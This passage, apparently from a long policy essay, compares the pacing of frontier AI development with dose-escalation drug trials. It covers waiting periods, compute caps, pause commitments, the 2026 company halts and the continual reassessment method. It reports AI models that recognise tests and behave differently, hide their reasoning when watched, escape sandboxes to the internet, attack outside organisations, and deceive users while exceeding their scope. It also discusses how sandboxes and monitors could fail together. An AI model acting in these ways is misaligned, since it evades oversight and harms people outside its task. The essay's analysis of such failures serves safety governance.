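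Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay AI capable of fully automating AI research by about two months, and AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland regards these estimates as very uncertain. They assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, which he considers generous. They also rely on the same group's model as Gould and Bostock's estimates, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

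Whether a few months is enough depends on what the time is for. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei hoped in his September essay that slowing down might add a year or two, which his proposed wait would not. Two extra months would still help anyone who wants to finish a safety test, but would be much less useful to someone who hopes to solve alignment before AI systems can automate research.

A company that waits alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei described a six-week delay to his company's next training run as very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal minimum wait that applied to all of them would therefore put each one at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary wait.

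### Waits longer than the gap between releases

Anthropic released its main models in 2026 less than 60 days apart. The table shows when a 60-day wait starting on each model's release date would have ended. A real wait would start when training finished, so it would end somewhat earlier.

| Release in 2026 | Days since the previous one | 14-day wait ends | 60-day wait ends | 90-day wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
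| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | | 23 June | 8 August | 7 September |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 45 | 7 August | 22 September | 22 October |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 39 | 15 September | 31 October | 30 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 21 | 6 October | 21 November | 21 December |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 48 | 23 November | 8 January | 7 February |

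With a 14-day wait, each model would have been available for capability research before the next one came out. With a 60-day wait, staff would have been using Fable 5.1 on 9 November, although two newer models had been released. With a 90-day wait, they would have been using Opus 5, released in July. The rule might not have applied to some of these models, because it covers only those that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do.

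The gaps between releases are also much shorter than clinical practice would call for. On the 30-day assumption, about 59% of the problems in Fable 5.1's predecessor would have surfaced before Fable 5.1 came out, but only 38% of Fable 5.1's own problems would have surfaced before Opus 5.5 came out. Clinical investigators working at that speed would regularly give a new dose while people were still falling ill from the last one, and they would struggle to tell which dose was responsible. A company with three recent models in use has the same difficulty when its staff find damage and the logs don't record which model caused it.

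The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer lag, with companies using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research and development. If time horizons doubled every four months, researchers would then be working with models whose time horizons were about a fifth as long as those of the newest ones. The public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which the group thinks would help society respond. Auditors would have to judge which work counted as AI research, and companies could dispute what qualified for any safety exemption.

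AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise its staff could go on building stronger models with a system that outsiders had never examined. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can cause harm through internal use, and that thieves could steal its weights before release. METR therefore recommends earlier tests for dangerous capabilities and better forecasts before training.

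### Testing more often during training

A developer can gain observation time without stopping work by saving a copy of the model every few days and starting to test each copy immediately, while training continues. Annawang's proposal takes this approach. It lets developers keep training during the wait because a rule that stopped training would give them a reason to save fewer copies for testing.

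If a company saved a copy of its model every five days and had to wait 30 days before using each one, then after the first month it would always have a tested copy between 30 and 35 days old. Staff would always have a model to use, though it would be about a month behind the newest one. The tests would be less informative if the final model differed greatly from the tested copy. Later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, often cause such differences, so the proposal leaves open how similar a tested copy must be to the one staff eventually use.

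*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes that developers test more and more often as a training run approaches the performance of the previous leading model. If early tests suggested a sudden jump in ability, or a result far beyond the frontier, training would stop automatically. A developer using a new method would first try it with far less compute than the leading model had used, then pause and compare the results.

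Most schedules based on multiples of compute do the opposite. Suppose a run uses four times the compute of the last one and takes 100 days, so that it reaches the old model's compute on day 25. Tests at every doubling would fall on days 50 and 100, so the longest interval would come last, when the model is strongest and least familiar. With steps of 33%, the tests would fall on about days 33, 44, 59 and 78, with a final one at the end. Even these intervals grow longer, so Hillebrandt's plan would need still smaller steps in the second half.

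Log-perplexity is easy enough to measure at every saved copy of the model. Tests of dangerous abilities take more effort, but Hillebrandt notes that abilities can lag behind improvements in log-perplexity, so a developer that relied on it alone could miss the point at which a dangerous skill appeared. A practical schedule would track log-perplexity throughout training and run the ability tests whenever it fell faster than expected.

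Frequent tests are good at catching sudden changes in ability, but they don't replace waiting. If an agent's misbehaviour develops over three weeks of work, twenty one-day tests won't reveal it. Similarly, investigators in a drug trial can't discover a kidney reaction that starts in week 15 by taking more blood samples in week 1.

### Compute ceilings on a fixed timetable

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes a common schedule for the whole industry. A regulator would limit the size of training runs and raise the limit every 1 January. Companies would register their plans beforehand, including the conditions under which they would stop a run. The regulator would treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, test them for six months, and on 31 December approve those that passed. If no model of the new size passed, the next increase would wait until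 one did.

This plan is the closest of those described here to a dose-escalation trial. The year's models are the cohort, the regulator has a fixed period to observe them, and the next step depends on the result. The plan also reduces the pressure to hurry, since a company that finished training in January would get approval no earlier than one that finished in June. Safety researchers would have a year to study each generation before they had to judge the one after next. Under the 30-day assumption, six months of observation would uncover almost 99% of the problems that surface in testing.

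The weakness is that a ceiling on raw compute doesn't limit effective compute. If the ceiling rose fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would still grow twelvefold. The proposal lists later improvements, such as letting a model reason for longer, among its unsolved problems. One commenter worried that a company with a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might use the resulting model internally and never submit it. The commenter also expected the regulator to stop approving models altogether as they approached superintelligence, because all of them would be somewhat dangerous.

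Six months may also be too long in some years and too short in others. Trial investigators can lengthen an observation window if they learn that a drug stays in the body longer than expected, but a calendar-based timetable makes such adjustments harder. The proposal allows a shorter period if the regulator's tests become faster and more reliable, and raises the question of whether the regulator should be able to adjust the limits with notice.

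In a newer plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research, instead of the size of a single run. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example disclosure, capability research gets 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year, much longer than the delay from a 60-day wait.

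A cap of this kind has no observation window, but it would delay each new model, giving testers and the public more time with the existing ones. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap would slow companies immediately, while a wait would have more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

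### When the model recognises the test

All these schedules depend on a model behaving the same way during the window as it would afterwards. This is reasonable to expect of a drug, which can't tell whether it is in a trial. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that researchers testing GPT-6 Astra found it could tell around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

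Suppose a model recognises half of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 1,500 of 3,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the highest failure rate compatible with them rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If problems also surface half as fast for the same reason, the share found within 14 days falls from 28% to 15%, and the share found within 60 days falls from 75% to 50%. Waiting longer makes up for this loss.

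A high recognition rate is harder to overcome. GPT-5.2's lowest recognition rate on ordinary tests was 98.9%. If a model recognised tests at that rate and behaved well whenever it did, only about 33 of 3,000 runs would count, and the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. This is close to a worst case, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. But if a model misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is watching, 90 days of tests would reveal no more than 14 days.

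The usual reply is to observe the model in real work. *Joey KL's Shortform* proposes gradual deployment as an additional layer of assurance, because it is hard to build a test that a capable model will mistake for ordinary use. Companies already collect such evidence when their staff or early customers use a new model, but Joey KL sees little sign that they use it systematically in their safety decisions.

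This reply conflicts with a strict wait. Under annawang's rule, a company could use a new model only for safety testing during the wait, so all the evidence would come from situations where the model is most likely to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's rule blocks only capability research, so the company could still use the model under monitoring during the 14 days. Monitored use would give better evidence about behaviour, but it would also expose the company's systems, and perhaps its customers, to any problems the wait was meant to reveal.

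In the first stage of an observation window, testers could look for severe problems in a sealed environment. In the second, a small group could use the model for real work, with few permissions and complete logs. If each stage lasted 30 days, the window would last 60 days, which is Amodei's lower figure. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, could make the first stage harder for the model to recognise as a test. But each replay covers only the model's next reply or one agent session, so problems that take weeks to develop could show up only in the second stage.

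## Commitments to pause as stopping rules

An observation window protects people only if a bad result stops the next step. Trial investigators write stopping rules in advance that specify which results will do so. AI developers have published similar promises since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic halted training, testing or releases several times in 2026, but hardly any of those halts followed from such a promise.

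### What a clinical stopping rule contains

Stopping rules in drug trials work partly because investigators fix them before the first dose, when nobody has a promising result to protect. The rules should be clear enough that two doctors with the same records would agree on whether one applies. The trial plan also sets the conditions for resuming.

The people running a clinical trial don't control the stopping rule alone. In a small early trial, the committee that reviews each cohort often includes the sponsor's own doctors. But an ethics committee and a regulator have approved the plan, and investigators can't loosen it without going back to them.

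A rule that lacks one of these features is easy to get around. If the trigger is vague, the team can argue that it hasn't happened. If the sponsor alone applies the rule, the people with the most to lose from a halt decide whether to have one. And if nobody has written down what allows a restart, the halt may end just because people have grown tired of it.

### If-then commitments

People working on AI policy took up the idea mainly under the name of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model can do a specific dangerous thing, and to delay release or further development if those protections aren't ready. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could walk a novice through building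 a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

People who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. A developer that thinks the danger is remote gives up almost nothing by signing a commitment to pause, just as a drug company that expects no side effects loses nothing by accepting a stopping rule. Signing is therefore weak evidence of what the developer will do when the rule requires it to pause.

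Because the trigger is a capability, an if-then commitment would not have caught GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults lay in how it behaved.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the best-known pledge in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. It committed to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of the safety measures the policy required for them. Tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger the pause, and the company could resume once the measures were in place. But Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

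In May 2025, days before it released the first model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic lowered the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the company might have been out of compliance before the change. He also gave innocent explanations for the change, such as that Anthropic had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. An outside monitor could have determined whether the company had been in compliance.

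Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which the version in force since July still requires.

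A drug company could not defend a rule like that, because a rival's trial does not change the danger to its own volunteers. Anthropic's position makes more sense for AI, where a less careful rival can expose the same public to the same risk. In medicine, the regulator would stop the rival too. But the new condition replaces a question that testers can investigate with one about market position. The leading companies will usually be able to justify continuing, since they are rarely more than a few months apart.

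The risk reports also serve a different purpose from a stopping rule, since they set out why the company may continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change.

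| Rule | Can its owner change it alone? | Trigger | Who applies it | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial plan | No | A defined harm | Investigators and a safety committee, under a regulator | Conditions in the plan |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | A capability found in tests | Anthropic | The safety measures for that capability |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | Its judgement of the risk and of its lead | Anthropic | Not fixed in advance |
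| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | A High or Critical capability | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient |

### A rule that works in half an hour

OpenAI's newer monitoring procedure resembles a clinical stopping rule more closely than its framework does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

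Under OpenAI's procedure, the default is to stop the run, and suspicion is enough to do so, as with a reaction that is "at least possibly related" to a drug. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference being monitored. But the research team whose run would stop takes part in the decision, and OpenAI describes no conditions for restarting the run.

The first known test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents until about a week after the break-in.

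### The halts of 2026

The table leaves out OpenAI's earlier suspension of internal access to its long-running model. "None known" means the company has not cited any rule that required it to stop.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Condition for restarting | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from July | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | None known | None known |
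| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run until 28 August | Better isolation and monitoring, and stronger evidence of alignment | Partly |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Confidence in additional safeguards | For the affected run at most |
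| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded its scope | One release | None, though OpenAI may train new models from the same base | None known |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident | Pre-training of its next frontier model, from November to January at the earliest | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | None known |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Better systems for detecting and preventing misuse | None known |

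Anthropic disclosed the summer halt on 31 August. Fortune (2026) reported that METR would review the incidents, and that Anthropic attributed them to "motivated reasoning" by Mythos 5, which had kept to its initial conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. The halt did not result from a published pledge, as version 3.0 had removed the old one five months earlier.

A written rule had some influence at OpenAI in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, while Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to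 pausing.

The company tightened controls more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Investigators who stop dosing on suspicion also act before they are certain.

But the rule can't explain the whole halt. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already suspended the use of frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published a week before the Astra announcement, reports chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the incident had forced a pause in training. The two-week pause also covered more than Astra.

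OpenAI set its conditions for resuming during the halt. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security and safety requirements. That was better than resuming with no requirements, and OpenAI had learned a good deal from the attack that it couldn't have written into conditions in June. A drug sponsor, however, would have needed its conditions in writing beforehand.

In September, the monitoring procedure covered only the run that had escaped. OpenAI chose to stop much more, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively.

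OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case. According to Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called the decision to pull the model part of the "normal course" of business, because it wouldn't have been good for users. A company doesn't need a stopping rule to drop a bad product. But its ordinary commercial judgement gives outsiders much less protection from a model that customers would like and that is dangerous to other people.

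Anthropic's November halts are the only ones in the table that were not prompted by a failure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has not published criteria for satisfactory progress, and it will be judging work that it needs to finish before it can train its next product.

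### A common limit for every developer

A halt by one company does little if its rivals continue, so several proposals would bind all of them. In September, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) called in *An Alien Mind* for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns until the companies had common safety standards. In November he proposed that developers agree on a capability limit, measured partly by log-perplexity, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

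Pachocki's example of the required milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. Unlike most stopping rules, which specify a harm and leave the fix open, his specifies the fix first, so developers would know what to work on before they reached the limit. The milestone still needs a test, because a company could call a new monitor a successor even if it missed half of the bad behaviour.

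Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that Pachocki does not give the first limit or a date for it. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects new abilities, is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added a broader proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each threshold, and the first would concern whether people can reliably monitor the model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points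 out that Altman and Brockman don't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

An older plan, *Coordinated Pausing*, gives the sequence in more detail. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause too. They analyse the capability, add precautions, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Similarly, drug regulators sometimes halt trials of several drugs that share a mechanism after one of them has hurt someone.

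Under this plan, one company's bad result affects every company. That is reasonable if the models resemble each other, as the 2026 break-ins by models from four companies suggest they do. The plan also gives developers a reason to hide a failed test, because reporting it would anger the rest of the industry. Someone outside the companies therefore needs to do the testing.

### Amodei's five principles

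Amodei would put the outside check into law. He lists five elements that he thinks legislation should contain.

One principle is the risk assessment before training, which he would also require before a company lets its staff use a new frontier model. Another is testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Mathur reports that regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. The independent evaluators would also work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. The remaining two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, through the waiting period, and pacing, which would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

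A legislature, a regulator and evaluators working inside the company would together supply much of what company policies lack. The legislature would set the rule, the regulator would apply it, and the evaluators would see whether anyone was ignoring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

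The proposal is weaker on triggers. Amodei offers an early outline, but the proposal's effect depends on where the thresholds lie and how much improvement in safety counts as enough. A regulator that could block a model but had no written standard would have to make each decision under pressure from a company with a finished product and a lot of money at stake.

The two companies agree on more than their rivalry suggests. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed log-perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and that neither company proposes stopping development altogether. They differ mainly on whether developers or the law should decide, and OpenAI's position on this is not quite settled. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI held in June that "democratic governments", not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need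 to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. The November essay gives governments no specific role. Companies could agree on a standard first and legislators could adopt it later, but until then it would not bind a company that left.

No such agreement existed by the end of November. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

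### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Under an if-then commitment, development continues until somebody finds a danger. When a safety case is required, the work doesn't start if the case fails, even if nobody has found anything wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries.

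In dose escalation, a committee that has no data from the last cohort doesn't approve the next dose, however confident the sponsor is.

OpenAI proposed applying this to training on 29 September, a day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a safety case based on containment, monitoring, and training that discourages misbehaviour. Developers would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, have their own models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for this rate that would block further progress.

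Combining safeguards matters because no developer can run enough tests to prove that a serious failure is very rare. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the layers fail independently, an undetected escape happens once in a million runs. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitors. If every escape went unnoticed, the rate would be one in 100,000, ten times as high. A safety case must therefore justify the assumption of independence as well as the three numbers.

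OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system, in which a model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by staff and another before public release. Mowshowitz thought the proposal would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he wasn't sure it would be enough.

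The reviewers are still OpenAI's own. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI writes that these bodies "may" be involved, so it is unclear how often they are. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has criticised the company's restructuring, believes that the committee can effectively approve or halt a release, and calls the July incident the most significant test of that arrangement so far. A board committee is more independent than a project team, but a drug sponsor could not use its own board in place of a regulator.

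### Approval on the drug model

The most direct way to apply clinical practice to AI would be to require a licence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a government sets the minimum experiments for a product, and permission to sell it depends at least partly on the results.

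Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can change a model every week, and other companies build products on top of it, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to design the required experiments. Harms can also spread beyond the user, and responsibility is divided among many firms. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to need better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules before approval could work well.

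In the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face suffered its damage during a test, so a licence to sell would have come too late to prevent it. Medicine has a separate control for the testing stage. In the United States, a company must submit its plan to the FDA at least 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The agency can impose a clinical hold during those 30 days or at any later point, and the company may not proceed until the agency agrees.

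The power to block internal training that Amodei describes is closer to a clinical hold than to a sales licence. It also avoids part of the problem of definitions that Carpenter and Ezell raise, because a regulator can identify a training run more easily than all the products that will come from it. But the regulator would still have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether the rules survive pressure

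Supporters of advance commitments don't trust anyone, including themselves, to decide well in the week before a launch. A company that has published its rule must either follow it or break it in public. OpenAI provided some evidence for their view in August, when it slowed its most valuable project and cited a document it had first published in 2023.

Critics can cite Anthropic's decision in February to give up the industry's best-known pause pledge when the pledge threatened to slow it down relative to its competitors. In August, just as the Critical level applied for the first time, OpenAI also announced that it would revise its framework. The two revisions shouldn't count equally, because OpenAI's accompanying changes added requirements, including monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Trial investigators amend their plans too, but they need someone else's approval, which neither company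 needed.

Vague commitments are harder to defend. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe almost any set of safeguards. In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He may well mean it, but nobody can say what observation would lead Anthropic to that conclusion.

The critics' remaining complaint is about incentives. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is better off continuing whatever its rivals do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. A public promise changes this only if breaking it would hurt the company, or if rivals can see that the company is keeping it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow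 comparable standards.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's September pause, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost and a weak source for anything beyond the dates. In September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its largest models until the end of the year unless OpenAI or another rival caught up. This would have tied Anthropic's restraint to that of its rivals without a formal agreement.

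Pausing may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, but this is poor evidence because it is a single day's price, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Anthropic itself wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

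Some critics distrust the companies' motives. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to pause, with the leading developers taking part and showing credibly that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Common Dreams (2026) reports a more concrete objection from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Outsiders can check that promise against the bills the company supports in 2027.

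Others distrust the regulator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will be, so case-by-case approval would let companies present continued development as safe. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in check, and that big companies would write the rules to keep small ones out.

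Westover and Sheffield's objection is the more serious one for a drug-style system. A cancer regulator can rely on decades of trials that show which animal results predict human harm, while AI testers are still finding that models that look safe in one simulation can misbehave in another. But the objection applies at least as strongly to the companies' own decisions. If nobody can tell which models are safe, that is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer and to refuse approval when the proof is missing.

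A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations exist. The condition for restarting depends on Congress, not on evidence about the models.

### What the time is for

Stopping a clinical trial protects the next volunteer while investigators find out what went wrong, but it does not make the drug less toxic. Similarly, a pause does not by itself make an AI model safer.

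Amodei uses this point to explain why he now favours slowing down, though he saw little sense in it in 2023. It was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time, because models couldn't act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

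His argument implies that a commitment to pause should say what work will happen during the pause. Anthropic has done part of this. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those figures measure effort, so nobody can tell from them whether the next model will be better behaved, just as nobody could tell from a count of laboratory staff whether a drug had become less toxic.

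The repair can also be too narrow, as OpenAI's was in July, when its agents got out again within days. After the September escape, the company changed its training conditions, and it now believes frontier models should be trained without any live internet access.

A pause can also make the next step larger. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If more chips and more efficient methods kept raising a developer's effective compute at the fifteenfold yearly rate used earlier, six weeks would add about 37%. A developer that used all of that in the delayed run would take a step slightly larger than the 33% steps at the end of a cancer trial. A stopping rule for AI would therefore also have to limit the size of the first run after a halt, and none of the halts in 2026 came with a published limit of that kind.

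## Forecasting the next step before taking it

Limiting the size of a step requires estimating its effects beforehand. In the 3+3 design, investigators make no such estimate and only follow a rule for responding to results at the current dose level. In a model-based design, they fit a curve linking dose to harm, update it after each cohort, and use it to choose the next dose. AI developers can fit similar curves linking compute to capability, and could use them to limit the size of the next training run.

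### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, argued that investigators in a phase I cancer trial need to find the dose with a chosen rate of harm, such as 25%, and to treat each patient at whichever dose currently seems closest to it. The curve relating dose to harm only has to be accurate around the target dose.

In a common version, investigators first guess the rate of dose-limiting toxicity at every dose level. They then assume that the true rates are those guesses raised to an unknown power, θ:

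true rate at a level = (starting guess)^θ

If θ is 1, the guesses were right. If it is above 1, the drug is safer than the investigators thought at every dose, and if it is below 1, the drug is more dangerous. Because θ is the only unknown, a result at any dose changes the estimates for all doses.

*A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* (Wages and Petroni, 2018) gives an example with five dose levels and a target of 25%. The first two patients take the lowest dose, where the starting guess is 8%, and neither comes to harm. If θ were 1, the chance of that result would be 0.92², or 85%. If θ were 0.5, the harm rate at that level would be 28% and the chance would be 51%. If θ were 2, the chance would be 99%. The software weights each possible θ by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how likely it made the result, and lowers its estimate for level 3 from 25% to 21%. That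 corresponds to a θ of about 1.13, which gives the other figures in the second row.

| Estimated harm rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 8% | 16% | 25% | 35% | 46% |
| After two unharmed patients at level 1 | 6% | 13% | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| After two more at level 2 | 4% | 10% | 18% | 27% | 38% |

Level 3 is now closest to the target, but the trial cannot skip untested levels, so the next two patients take level 2. They are also unharmed, so level 4 becomes the closest and the trial moves up to level 3. One of the first four patients there has a dose-limiting toxicity, and the trial stays at that level.

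In simulated trials of 24 patients, the method chose the right level 60% of the time. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* reports that it did so about 45% of the time in the first scenario that O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher simulated, which had six levels and a target of 20%. Results vary with the starting guesses and how the true rates are spaced.

The rule against skipping levels matters because the curve can point to a dose far above any yet tested. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial whose first three patients took 0.5 milligrams per square metre of body surface a day without harm. The curve then pointed to the highest planned dose, 6 milligrams, twelve times as much. The investigators gave 3 milligrams instead, and one patient in three had a dose-limiting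 toxicity. Their final estimate of the risk of such a toxicity at 6 milligrams was 53%, so that dose would probably have harmed one or two patients out of three.

The method also has no stopping rule of its own, so it always recommends continuing unless one is added, as Brock notes in *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to software for such trials. Investigators usually add one, such as ending the trial if even the lowest dose is very likely to be too toxic.

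Few trials use these designs. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review that found them in 5.4% of 1,712 phase I cancer trials published between 2008 and 2014. The reasons they list include a shortage of expertise and a fear that doctors cannot overrule the curve's recommendation. In practice a committee makes the decision, as the investigators did in the leukaemia trial.

### Limiting the chance of an overdose

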